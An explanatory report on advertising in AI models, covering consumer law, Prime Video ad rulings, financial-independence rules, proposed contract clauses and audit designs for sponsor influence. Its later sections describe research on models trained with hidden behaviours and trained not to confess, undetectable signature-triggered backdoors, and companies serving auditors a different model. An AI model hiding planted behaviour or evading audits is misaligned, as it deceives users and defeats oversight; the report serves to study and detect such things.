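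Britain, which is outside the EU, was more permissive. Meta introduced a subscription there in September 2025 for £2.99 a month on the web, without offering a free, less personalised version. The data protection regulator, which had pressed for a lower price than Meta first proposed, welcomed it. Regulators in different countries can therefore disagree about whether the same basic offer gives users a fair choice, partly because of the price.

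OpenAI's European offer is closer to Meta's revised offer than to Meta's original one. Its August policy describes personalised ads for people who consent, generic ads for those who don't, and no ads for those who pay for Plus or Pro or accept lower limits on Free. Personalised ads weren't available at first in the EU or Switzerland. In June OpenAI said it would show ads only to Europeans who opted in, according to Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules*. By August it was relying on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent, to show generic ads.

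A European who dislikes personalised ads can therefore refuse them without paying OpenAI. If she does pay, OpenAI can still train its models on her conversations until she opts out in her settings.

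## Contract terms that would bar sponsor influence

OpenAI made its longest-lasting promise about advertising in January, when it wrote, "We'll always offer a way to not see ads in ChatGPT", and added that this would include a paid tier without them. It didn't say which tier or what that tier would cost, so OpenAI could put ads on Plus, keep a single ad-free plan at $500 a month and still honour the promise.

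A subscriber who wants protection from sponsors needs a subscription agreement with more exact wording than that, and a remedy if the company breaks it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

In its January announcement, OpenAI also said that the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans "will not include ads." That is clearer, but OpenAI didn't say how long those plans would stay ad-free.

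OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." This promise covers only ads. It didn't cover the 4% commission on Instant Checkout, about which OpenAI made a separate promise, and it wouldn't cover a publisher's discount in return for prominent links.

In *Advertising Will Change AI*, David Fewer of CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, criticises OpenAI's principles because they are in the present tense and don't commit the company to anything later. He calls answer independence "a marketing pitch, not an obligation". He is right about that principle, but OpenAI did write "always" about avoiding ads and "never" about selling data to advertisers. The "always" promise is weak because so many different plans would satisfy it.

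Anthropic's February statement covers more, because it rules out sponsored answers as well as ads. But Anthropic also wrote that if it needed to "revisit this approach", it would be transparent about its reasons. It didn't promise advance notice, so it could publish its reasons on the day the ads appeared.

Anthropic's wording may also leave room for commissions. The company wants the user, not an advertiser, to start any dealings with third parties. If a user asks Claude to buy running shoes, a commission from the shoe shop would arguably fit that principle, because the user started the dealings. Anthropic says Claude's only incentive today is to give a helpful answer and that it would "like to preserve that", but a subscriber couldn't hold the company to this aim.

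Both companies made these promises in announcements. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 and Anthropic's consumer terms from October 2025 predate the announcements and contain neither promise. Under its terms, OpenAI gave users outside Europe at least 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that would seriously disadvantage them, and gave refunds only where the law required them. Anthropic reserved the right to modify its service without notice. OpenAI's terms also had a clause making them the entire agreement with the user, which would help it argue that a blog post isn't part of the contract. Unless the companies have since added their promises to their terms, a subscriber would have trouble suing for breach of contract if a promise were broken.

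A public promise can still have legal force under consumer protection law. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics. The company had promised not to share its customers' details, rented them to marketers anyway, and then rewrote its policy to allow this. It settled the case and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The FTC could make a similar case against an AI company that broke a promise about sponsors, but a penalty that small wouldn't deter AI companies.

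By advertising its promise to keep Claude ad-free, Anthropic has made that promise easier to use against it. In its Super Bowl commercial, a man asks an AI therapist for help talking to his mother, and the therapist recommends a dating app for meeting older women, according to Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's current rules prohibit dating ads, so it wouldn't accept one for that app. But OpenAI can change its rules whenever it likes, and it has done so often.

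### Seven revisions of OpenAI's ad rules

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) set out who may advertise in ChatGPT, what they may advertise and which conversations may carry ads. OpenAI published the rules in March and had revised them seven times by 20 November.

| 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|
| April | Ended the automatic block on ads near medical, legal and financial advice |
| May | Explained how OpenAI reviews ads and enforces its rules |
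| July | Added rules for advertisers, and specified which health and financial ads it may approve |
| August | Clarified the limits on housing and job ads |
| August | Allowed ads for legal services in the United States |
| September | Clarified that OpenAI may refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position |
| November | Gave more detail on where ads may appear and who may advertise |

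The April revision matters most for judging OpenAI's promises. In January, OpenAI said that during its test, ads would not be eligible to appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Less than three months after the first ads appeared, it replaced part of that rule with a judgment about each conversation. OpenAI still doesn't show ads to someone discussing their own sensitive health condition, or that of a relative or close friend. But an ad from an approved American dentist could now appear near a general question about dental implants.

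The range of advertisers has grown too. According to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), the rules had changed four times by 12 August. OpenAI may now approve American ads for health insurance, credit cards and personal loans, but it still refuses ads for debt settlement and credit repair, as well as political ads.

OpenAI made each of these changes on its own, and subscribers had no contractual right to object because the rules are for advertisers. If OpenAI's protection against sponsor influence were in a similar policy, the company could rewrite it just as easily. Frequent changes are normal for a new product, though, and several of these made the rules clearer or stricter. OpenAI also publishes a list of its revisions, and none of them put ads on Plus or Pro.

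### What courts decided about ads on Prime Video

Amazon was sued in the United States and Germany for putting ads on Prime Video in 2024. The cases show how courts treat people who paid for an ad-free service that later added ads.

Wilbert Napoleon of California sued Amazon in February 2024, eight months after renewing his annual Prime membership. According to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Prime Subscriber Suit Against Amazon Over Ads*, he pointed to Amazon's 2011 announcement of "commercial-free" streaming. Other members joined him in accusing Amazon of breaking its contract and violating Washington State's consumer protection law.

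Prime's terms said that the fee wouldn't go up before a member's next renewal, so the court had to decide whether adding ads and charging $2.99 a month to avoid them was a price increase. Judge Barbara Rothstein ruled that it was "a benefit modification", which the terms allowed, as McCarty reported for Movieguide. She also found it undisputed that Amazon had "never promised" Prime members an ad-free service, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Can you add advertising to an ad free service*. She dismissed the case for good on 16 July 2025 (Riley, 2025, *Amazon Beats Class Suit Over Prime Video Ads For Good*), and the members appealed the next month (MediaPost, *Amazon Subscribers Want Appeals Court To Revive Claims Over Streaming Ads*).

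Two German courts have reached opposite conclusions about the same Amazon email. On 3 January 2024 Amazon emailed its German members that films and series would carry some ads from 5 February, that members didn't need to do anything, and that they could avoid the ads for €2.99 a month.

The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled against Amazon on 16 December 2025, in a case brought by the federation of German consumer organisations. The court concluded that paying Prime Video members were entitled to films without interruptions, and that Amazon needed their consent to add any. It acknowledged that the terms didn't specify how much advertising a film could contain. But Amazon had repeatedly called the ads a "change" in its email, and the price of avoiding them was almost a third of the €8.99 monthly fee. The court ordered Amazon to email members a correction once the ruling became final.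 It didn't order refunds, which the federation hadn't requested.

The consumer centre in the state of Saxony sought refunds in a separate class action that 324,000 people had joined, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Gescheiterte Sammelklage*. It asked for members who had paid to avoid the ads to get that money back, and for everyone else to get at least half of their Prime fees since the ads began.

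Bavaria's highest court (BayObLG) dismissed that case on 17 July 2026. German media law generally allows a service like Prime Video to show ads, so the court looked for a clear sign in the terms that Amazon had given up that right, and found none. The terms for the same Prime membership did promise ad-free music, which suggested that Amazon had left video out deliberately. The court also rejected the argument that years of uninterrupted films obliged Amazon to continue. The 2011 announcement didn't support the claim, because it concerned an American service.

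The Bavarian court explicitly disagreed with the earlier ruling, which it noted wasn't final. Its own decision was open to appeal at the Federal Court of Justice, so German law on this isn't settled. The comparison with Amazon Music is still the most useful part of either judgment for someone drafting a contract, because a few words in the terms would probably have changed the result.

Courts have been stricter about prices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down Amazon's 2022 price increase for Prime in that country, according to inFranken's *Preiserhöhung gekippt*. In the American case, Amazon could not raise a member's fee until she renewed, but it could add ads during the year she had already paid for. A company that wants more money from its subscribers may therefore face less legal resistance if it makes the service worse and charges them to restore it than if it raises the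 price.

ChatGPT Plus subscribers are in a better position than Prime members were, because OpenAI has said in writing that their plan won't include ads. But Prime members could see the ads they were suing over. A subscriber whose assistant had secretly begun to favour sponsors wouldn't know she had a reason to sue.

### Rules for independent financial advice

Financial advisers have long earned commissions on the products they recommend, so regulators and professional bodies have had to define what it means to advise without being paid by a seller. An AI contract could borrow from their definitions.

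In the United States, an adviser who calls herself *fee-only* tells clients that only they pay her. The CFP Board, which certifies financial planners, lets them use the term only if neither they nor their firm receives "sales-related compensation". This covers commissions, referral fees, revenue sharing and most other benefits that depend on what a client buys or sells. The rule also applies to related parties, such as a relative or a company the planner controls, when they earn such money in connection with her work for clients. A planner who charges $2,000 for a financial plan can't call herself fee-only if her husband's insurance agency earns a commission on the policy she recommends.

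The board has enforced this against its members. Jeffrey and Kimberly Camarda, planners in Florida, described their advisory firm as fee-only while they owned an insurance business that took commissions. When the board decided to reprimand them publicly, they sued to stop it, and a federal judge ruled for the board in 2015.

The board also requires planners who call themselves "fee-based" to make clear that they aren't fee-only. The term usually describes advisers who take both fees and commissions. "Ad-free" causes much the same confusion about AI assistants.

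OpenAI couldn't call ChatGPT Plus fee-only under the standard for financial planners, because the company earns money from sellers through its other plans. Anthropic could use the term for Claude as long as it took no commissions.

The European Union has a rule that would suit a company with both kinds of plan. Under article 24(7) of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm that describes its advice as independent can't keep commissions or other benefits from third parties for that service, apart from minor non-monetary ones that it discloses. It must pass any commission on to the client in full. It must also consider a wide enough range of investments, not just those from companies with which it has close ties.

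A European firm may offer both independent advice and advice funded by commissions, but it must keep them separate, and the same person can't give both. If an AI model is the equivalent of that person, a company couldn't let sponsors influence the model on its free plan and use the same model for subscribers. It would need either a separate model for subscribers or a free plan whose answers were also independent. OpenAI says the answers on its free plan are independent.

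The EU rule binds only firms that call their advice independent, so a bank that prefers commissions can avoid the word and follow looser rules. An AI company could likewise sell an "ad-free" plan without claiming that its advice is independent. A contract should therefore state what the company may not do rather than rely on a label.

Both financial rules focus on who pays the adviser, which is easier to check than whether a payment changed her advice. An accountant can find a commission in a company's books, but detecting its effect on an assistant's answers would require testing the model.

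### Six clauses for a paid assistant

The clauses below are a starting point for a contract between an AI company and its subscribers. The first defines sponsor payments and bans them on the subscriber's plan.

> The company will not accept sponsor payments connected with this plan. A sponsor payment is anything of value that a third party gives to the company, or to a business it controls or shares revenue with, and that depends on what users see, choose or buy. It includes commissions, affiliate fees, and payments or discounts given in return for placement.

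This covers what the word "ads" leaves out. It also stops a company from collecting commissions through a sister company, as the Camardas did with their insurance business. But the company would lose the income that shopping agents could bring in. If a subscriber spent $50 a month through her agent, a 4% commission would be worth $2, a tenth of the price of Plus. The company would have to do without that money or charge her more.

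A company that sells ads on other plans also needs a clause to keep sponsors' money from reaching subscribers through a shared model.

> The company will not use sponsor payments, or records of clicks and purchases that follow ads, to train, instruct or evaluate any model that serves this plan or helps train a model that does. It will not use either to rank the results those models receive. No seller, investor or partner will rank higher because of its dealings with the company.

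The last sentence covers cases that a ban on payments would miss. OpenAI couldn't rank a merchant higher for using its checkout, even if the checkout were free, and it couldn't favour Amazon for investing in OpenAI. The clause bans sponsor influence whether or not the company discloses it. Fewer proposes a ban on "undisclosed commercial influence", which would still allow influence that the company labelled. In Salvi and colleagues' experiments, labels did little to change what people chose.

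The company would lose some useful information, because what people buy after seeing an ad can help show which products they like, but it could still learn from independent reviews. If it already uses ad data to train its free model, it would have to stop or pay to train a separate one. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's core model, so the clause should cost OpenAI little.

The third clause deals with what the company knows about its subscribers.

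> The company will not use a subscriber's conversations, purchases or payment for this plan to choose, price or measure ads on any service, or to define or describe an audience for advertisers. This term still covers that data if the subscriber changes plans or cancels.

Without this clause, a company could keep ads out of its assistant but still use subscribers' chats to sell ads elsewhere or tell advertisers how wealthy its subscribers are. The clause's second sentence protects someone who moves from Plus to Free. OpenAI would have to mark which data came from a paid plan and leave it out of ad measurement, a modest burden. Google and Meta would lose more because they earn most of their money from ads on their other services.

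Those protections are worth little if the company can withdraw them the next day, so the fourth clause limits changes.

> The company will email subscribers at least 90 days before it weakens any of these clauses. Each subscriber may then keep the old terms at the old price for another twelve months, or cancel and get a refund for any unused time. This clause overrides any general right to change the service.

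This would prevent what happened to Prime members when Amazon added ads in the middle of a year they had paid for. The final sentence is there because the American court relied on Amazon's general right to modify Prime's benefits. A refund matters mainly to people who pay in advance. Someone who had paid $240 for a year and left after four months would get $160 back, but a monthly subscriber would get $20 at most, so the year on the old terms is worth more to her.

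The terms would cost the company revenue by delaying ads or commissions. If it expected these to earn $2 a month from each subscriber, a one-year wait would cost $24 per subscriber, or $240 million for ten million subscribers. The company could still keep every clause and make the protected plan very expensive, much as Netflix raised the price of avoiding ads. A price cap would prevent that, but few companies would agree to a long-term cap while the cost of running their models changes so quickly.

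The fifth clause gives outsiders a way to find hidden breaches.

> Once a year, an independent auditor will inspect the company's sponsor contracts, model instructions, ranking rules and training records, and publish its conclusions about whether the company has kept to these clauses. The company may not dismiss the auditor because of its findings.

Subscribers can't inspect these records themselves, and no company would let millions of customers try. The Audit Bureau of Circulations checked newspapers' sales for advertisers, but readers never got a comparable check on editors' dealings with advertisers. The company would have to pay the auditor, give it access to trade secrets, and change any sponsor contracts whose confidentiality terms would keep the auditor out.

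The last clause sets the compensation in advance.

> If the auditor, a court or a regulator finds a breach, the company will pay every subscriber on the plan $12 for each month the breach lasted. Subscribers do not have to make a claim or prove a loss.

A fixed sum is necessary because a subscriber can almost never prove what she would have bought if the assistant had been honest. The Bavarian court refused to consider the claims of Prime members who paid the €2.99, because each would have had to show that Amazon's message caused her to pay. It also remarked that if Prime Video had been defective, €2.99 a month might be a way to measure the loss. The $12 here is the price difference between ChatGPT Plus and Go, the closest equivalent to that €2.99, though part of it pays for a better service.

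Whether $12 would deter a company depends on its chance of getting caught. If secret commissions earn it $2 a month from each subscriber and the chance of getting caught is one in four, the payment has to be more than $8 a month to make cheating unprofitable. If the chance is one in ten, it has to be more than $20, the whole price of Plus. These figures leave out the subscribers a company would lose in a scandal, but they show that the remedy needs a good audit, because a weak one would require a payment so large that no company would accept it.

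An honest company could still owe a large sum for a mistake. If an engineer forgot to remove an affiliate link and the resulting breach affected ten million subscribers for a year, the company would owe $1.44 billion. The contract could reduce the payment for mistakes that the company found, reported and fixed within 30 days. A company might also challenge the $12 in court, because American courts refuse to enforce a fixed sum that they consider a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss.

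Individual subscribers can't negotiate these terms, because they have to accept a company's standard contract or go without. A hospital group buying thousands of accounts has more bargaining power and could ask for the first two clauses and the audit in its own contract. Anthropic could most easily offer the first clause to everyone, since it says its revenue comes from subscriptions and business contracts, but it would give up the option of charging shops a commission when Claude buys things for people.

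## How an outside audit could test for sponsor influence

Suppose a mattress brand appears in 20% of ChatGPT's answers about mattresses in May, starts advertising there in June, and appears in 23% in July. The advertising may have caused the rise, but a good review, a new model or chance could also explain it.

Outsiders can audit an assistant in two ways. In a *behavioural audit*, they judge the assistant only by its answers to questions they choose, so anyone with enough accounts can run one. In an *inside audit*, they may see the model, its instructions, its training records or the company's contracts. For this they need the company's cooperation or a legal duty on it to give them access.

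### Comparing new advertisers with similar brands

When OpenAI extended its ad test in the spring, it repeated that ChatGPT's answers "remain independent and unbiased". Independence and lack of bias need different tests. A model that learned from the web may favour famous brands that have never paid OpenAI, so a high recommendation rate isn't evidence of sponsor influence. An audit of independence has to check whether the rate changes once a brand starts paying.

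For mattresses, it could work like this:

1. The auditors choose about 30 brands that don't yet advertise in ChatGPT, and a set of questions that real shoppers have asked. They fix the wording, because a small change can swamp the effect they are looking for. In the tests by Maier and colleagues, asking for a comparison table first nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations.
2. They ask every question repeatedly for three months on both Free and Plus accounts, with the same location and no chat history.
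3. They watch the Free accounts for ads, to learn when each brand starts advertising.
4. They match each new advertiser with five brands that haven't started and that had similar prices and recommendation rates beforehand.
5. They keep asking the same questions for another three months.
6. People who don't know which brands advertise count how often each one appears, and how often the assistant calls it the best choice.

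The auditors then calculate

D = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where A is the advertisers' recommendation rate, C is the rate for the comparison brands, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. If the advertisers rise from 20% to 27% while the others rise from 20% to 22%, D is 5 percentage points. The auditors should publish this plan before they start, so that they can't choose the most suspicious-looking brands afterwards.

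The comparison brands are necessary because ChatGPT's recommendations change all the time. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* reports that a marketing agency reviewed its clients' past data and found that their visibility in ChatGPT had been shifting since 1 December 2025. The agency called this a "smoking gun", but an ordinary model update could have had the same effect. The timing is weak evidence without a comparison between future advertisers and other brands.

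Comparison brands can't fully isolate the effect of advertising in ChatGPT, because a company that starts advertising there may be promoting itself elsewhere too. Rijo (2026), in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, reports that 25.4% of the pages cited in AI answers about the best products disclosed affiliate or other paid ties. That figure comes from an analyst who sells article placements, so it needs independent support. If a mattress brand pays for ten flattering articles in the month its ads begin, ChatGPT may recommend it more often without OpenAI favouring it. Auditors should therefore save the sources cited in each answer and check whether the rise remains in answers that don't cite the new articles.

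A randomised test would better separate the effect of advertising from that of a brand's other marketing. OpenAI dropped its $50,000 minimum spend when it opened its self-service ad tool, according to Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S*, so small firms can now take part. Researchers could recruit 40 brands that plan to advertise and randomly choose 20 to start three months before the rest. The two groups would then differ only by chance in their other marketing. The test would reveal little about favours for the largest sponsors, because they are unlikely to accept random start dates.

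Neither design can detect a change that helps every mattress seller, because advertisers and their rivals would gain equally and D would be zero. To detect such a change, auditors could compare questions in categories that OpenAI has opened to ads with questions in categories it hasn't. OpenAI began accepting American ads for legal services in August, but it still refuses ads for debt settlement. If ChatGPT's answers to everyday legal questions recommended paid lawyers more often after August, while its answers about debt recommended paid help no more than before, OpenAI would need to explain the difference. Auditors can no longer collect answers from before August, so they would need to start collecting them before OpenAI opens its next category.

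### Why comparing free and paid plans isn't enough

A simpler audit that compares answers to the same questions on ChatGPT Free and Plus would miss sponsor influence if both plans use the same influenced model, because the difference would be zero. In the table, the advertiser starts at 20% on both plans and the comparison brands don't change.

| What is happening | Advertiser's rate on Free, after its ads begin | Rate on Plus | Free minus Plus | Rise on Plus |
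|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sponsor influence | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Influence through a shared model | 25% | 25% | 0 | 5 points |
| Influence on Free only | 25% | 20% | 5 points | 0 |

The plan comparison can't distinguish the first row from the second, even though subscribers get sponsored advice in the second. It can also raise false alarms, because Plus includes stronger models, which may recommend different mattresses for reasons unrelated to money. Comparing countries with and without ads has the same weaknesses.

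Running the before-and-after test on both Free and Plus would solve this. It would also show whether subscribing protects users from sponsor influence. A rise on Free but not on Plus would mean that subscribers were paying for more independent answers, even though OpenAI says everyone already gets independent answers.

### How many answers an audit needs

The smaller the effect, the more answers it takes to tell it from chance. For a simple comparison of one brand before and after, the number needed in each period is

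n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

p₁ and p₂ are the recommendation rates before and after. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂ (its *power*). For a rise from 20% to 23%, the term in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.177 = 0.337. Dividing by 0.03² and multiplying by 7.84 shows that the audit needs about 2,900 answers before and 2,900 after.

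| Rise from 20% to | Independent answers needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 21% | 25,600 |
| 23% | 2,900 |
| 25% | 1,100 |
| 30% | 290 |
| 50% | 36 |

Crude influence would be easy to find. In the flight experiments by Wu and colleagues, most models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, so an audit should detect an instruction that strong within a few dozen answers. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by doctors. A clearly labelled ad raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. Detecting a change of that size takes about 240 answers per group.

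A company that wanted to avoid getting caught would keep the effect small. Raising a sponsor's recommendation rate by three percentage points would still add 30,000 recommendations over a million conversations about mattresses.

Subtracting the comparison brands' change adds noise, so the audit needs more answers. If the brands' appearances are unrelated, the number needed rises from 2,900 to about 5,700 with one comparison brand, or to about 3,500 with the average of five.

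These numbers also assume that the answers are independent. Asking ten questions 290 times each would produce 2,900 answers but cover only ten questions, and the assistant might favour sponsors on others. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If ρ is 0.1, an audit with 25 answers per question needs about 10,000 answers in each period to match 2,900 independent ones. With three answers per question it needs about 3,500, so adding questions is better than repeating them.

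An audit that tested 100 advertisers separately at the 5% significance level would flag about five even if none had influenced the answers. A single test of the average change across all new advertisers avoids this problem and uses more data, but it could miss a secret deal with just one of them.

Even if 2,900 answers in each period showed no change, the true change could still plausibly be as much as 2 points in either direction. The auditors could rule out a large effect on the questions they asked, but they couldn't certify that there was no effect.

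Audits of this size are practical. Lurie and colleagues' study of ChatGPT's ads covered more than 127,000 conversations, far more than this design requires.

### How unstable recommendations affect sampling

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an assistant's product advice varies without any known change in sponsorship. In early September, the researchers asked five systems 117 real shopping questions, three times each. The systems were the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the interfaces developers use to access each company's models, and the AI Overviews in Google Search. The researchers got responses to 1,536 of 1,755 attempts. The rest were missing mainly because Google often showed no overview.

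Two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared, on average, only 17.8% of the products that appeared in either answer. The overlap was 28.7% for Gemini and 42.1% for AI Overviews. The real overlaps are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, a screenshot of ChatGPT recommending a new advertiser doesn't prove sponsor influence, since the next answer might leave the brand out. An audit should decide in advance which names refer to the same product. Otherwise, a change in how the assistant writes a brand's name could look like a change in how often it recommends the brand.

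The developer interface is a poor substitute for the website in an audit, although it is easy to automate and lets auditors choose the model. When researchers sent the same question to both within a second, ChatGPT's two versions shared 12.0% of their source websites on average, and in 60.9% of pairs they shared none. For Gemini, the average was 14.8%. The cause is unclear and may be a difference in models or settings, so these gaps aren't evidence of anything improper. But an audit that tests only the developer interface could find no sponsor influence there and still miss it on the website that subscribers use.

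The study used ChatGPT without logging in, so its results don't cover Plus. Auditing what subscribers see requires paid accounts, but fifty Plus accounts would cost only $6,000 over six months. Collecting 3,500 answers a month would take about 70 questions per account, or two or three a day. Spreading the questions out also makes the accounts look like those of ordinary customers, which matters because a company that could recognise the auditors could give them answers with less sponsor influence than everyone else gets.

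The sources cited under an answer are only part of what affected it. ChatGPT's developer interface returned an average of 37 web pages per search but cited only about three in the answer. If a sponsor had paid to push a rival's page out of the search results, an auditor who looked only at citations would miss the change.

Auditors should also record how an assistant presents a product. ChatGPT used the language of personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. A sponsor could gain a lot by moving from fourth on a list to "my pick", even if its brand appeared no more often.

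*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* didn't test for sponsor influence, and its sample was too small to do so. If an audit compared 351 ChatGPT answers from before a brand began advertising with 351 from after, and 20% of the earlier answers recommended the brand, it could reliably detect a rise only if that share reached about 29%.

### What an inside audit could examine

Outside auditors can learn more by asking thousands of test questions than the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests, but they can't tell from the answers why a brand appeared more often. Auditors with inside access could trace the cause.

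| Record | Test | Sign of sponsor influence |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and payments | Match every payment from a seller, publisher or partner to a contract | Money that depends on recommendations or placement |
| Instructions to the model | Read every version used during the year | A preference for sponsors or for the company's own checkout |
| Ranking code | Rank the same products with only their sponsor status changed | A product moves up when marked as a sponsor |
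| Training scores | Score pairs of replies that differ only in the brand they recommend | Higher scores for sponsors |
| Training data | Trace where examples and ratings came from | Ad clicks or purchases used as a measure of a good answer |

The main advantage of inside access is that auditors can change a product's sponsor status and nothing else. In the ranking test, they can run the code once with a mattress labeled as an advertiser's and once without that label. If the label moves the mattress from twelfth place to third, its sponsor status caused the change, and auditors don't need 2,900 answers or comparison brands to show it.

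This is harder when other fields indirectly indicate who has paid. If the code favours products that offer fast checkout, and only paying shops can offer it, changing the field labelled "sponsor" will not change the results. The auditors need the contracts to know which other fields to change. They also need old versions of the instructions, because the company can change them at any time.

Contracts are probably the best place for auditors to start, because they show which sellers have paid for something that depends on users' choices. The auditors can then look for those sellers in the code and training records. But the company may have an incentive to favour a seller even if no contract mentions it, so finding nothing in the contracts wouldn't rule out sponsor influence.

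### Finding behaviour that someone has hidden

Researchers have tested how well auditors can find preferences that a model learned in training, which don't appear in any instruction. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Those three could study the model's internal numbers and its training data, while the fourth could only ask it questions. The experiment was small, but it suggests that seeing how a company trained its model helps auditors a great deal.

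Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, some models subtly promoted themselves, and others quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

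The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the most useful extra tool, which had another model write many varied opening passages for the suspect model to continue. On the models hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools.

Tools that read the model's internal activity did less well than the best question-based tools, which seems to contradict the lesson of the 2025 exercise. The results probably differ because none of these tools gave the investigator the original training data. Auditors testing for sponsor influence may therefore learn more from the scores and examples used in training than from the model's internal activity.

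One of the 14 behaviours resembles favouring certain customers. Some models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely noticed this through ordinary chat. When a tool made two of these models write the user's side of a conversation, they wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on the other. An assistant that favoured sponsors only when talking to rich users could be just as hard to catch unless the auditors tested it with many kinds of customer.

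An auditor testing for sponsor influence has an easier job in one respect than Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator, because she knows what to look for and can start with a list of advertisers. Their investigator had to guess what was wrong from a huge range of possibilities.

A newer method did better on some of the same behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that small changes made through extra training exposed the hidden behaviour in all seven models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed the behaviour in more than half of the relevant tests and at a rate more than 20 percentage points above an ordinary model's. A model with a sponsor effect of three points would have failed that screening, so the result is little evidence that the method can detect subtle favouritism.

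### Behaviour that no test can find

Some planted behaviour is impossible to detect by asking questions, however many the auditor asks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for *classifiers*, models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model to approve or refuse loans. The firm adds a *backdoor*, a secret way of changing the model's decisions, and sells applicants instructions for using it to get approved.

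The backdoor relies on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can create but that others can check. The model decides normally unless the last few digits of an application contain a valid signature, in which case it approves the loan. To find an application that triggers the backdoor, the bank would have to forge a signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical amount of computing can do that, so the bank can't find even one application on which the altered and unaltered models differ.

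A firm can hide a backdoor in any classifier it trains for a bank if the bank can only test the classifier's decisions. For two simpler types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even a bank with the complete model and all its training data can't tell whether it contains a backdoor. The firm follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers at the start, so checking the data and the code wouldn't expose the backdoor. The bank could prevent this particular trick by supplying the random numbers itself.

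Nobody has proved the stronger result for large language models, and sponsor influence is harder to hide than a backdoor. A mattress company, for example, would want the assistant to recommend its product to ordinary shoppers who ask ordinary questions. If a secret code in the product's listing triggered the recommendations, the same listing would turn up when auditors asked about mattresses, and they could measure the increase in recommendations without finding the code. They would miss it only if the trigger reached customers but not auditors, for instance through a hidden marker that the app added to certain users' requests. Even then, the company would have to pay for the recommendations, and the payment might show up in the accounts.

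### Checking that subscribers get the audited model

An audit doesn't help subscribers if the company gives the auditors a different model from the one its customers use. Outsiders often can't tell which model they are using. The ChatGPT website didn't show Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues which model was answering. When they asked, ChatGPT named gpt-5.6-luna, but they couldn't confirm this.

Auditors could ask the model they inspected and the live service the same questions, then compare the answers. They would quickly detect a completely different model, but to detect a version altered to favour one brand by three points, they would need as many answers as in the original audit.

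A digital fingerprint is more sensitive, because changing a single number in the model would change the fingerprint. The auditors would create it by running the model's file through a hash function such as SHA-256. They would also need fingerprints of the instructions and ranking code, because the company could use either to favour a sponsor without changing the model.

The fingerprint has to come from the computer that is answering subscribers, or the company could send the right string while running something else. Some processors can prove that it does by running software in a sealed area, called a *secure enclave*, and signing a statement of exactly what they have loaded. Apple has used a similar approach since 2024 for the servers that handle some of its AI requests. An iPhone sends the data for those requests only to servers running software that Apple has listed publicly.

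Enclaves can also protect trade secrets during an audit. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the model's owner and the evaluator each had code they didn't want to show the other. The design divides the code into small units and limits what the hidden parts can do, so the evaluator can approve code she can't read, knowing it won't leak her test questions. The enclave runs only after both sides agree. The pilot didn't fully implement this design, and it covered the test, not the service customers use.

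OpenAI changes its models and instructions too often for a yearly fingerprint to be of much use. A more realistic rule would require the company to log every change to what subscribers use and auditors to inspect a random sample. The log would need protection against later editing so that the company could not remove unfavorable entries before an audit.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outsiders already have some inside access to OpenAI, but for other purposes. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They are looking for problems such as models that deceive people or evade controls. None of the four organisations has announced a test of whether advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers.

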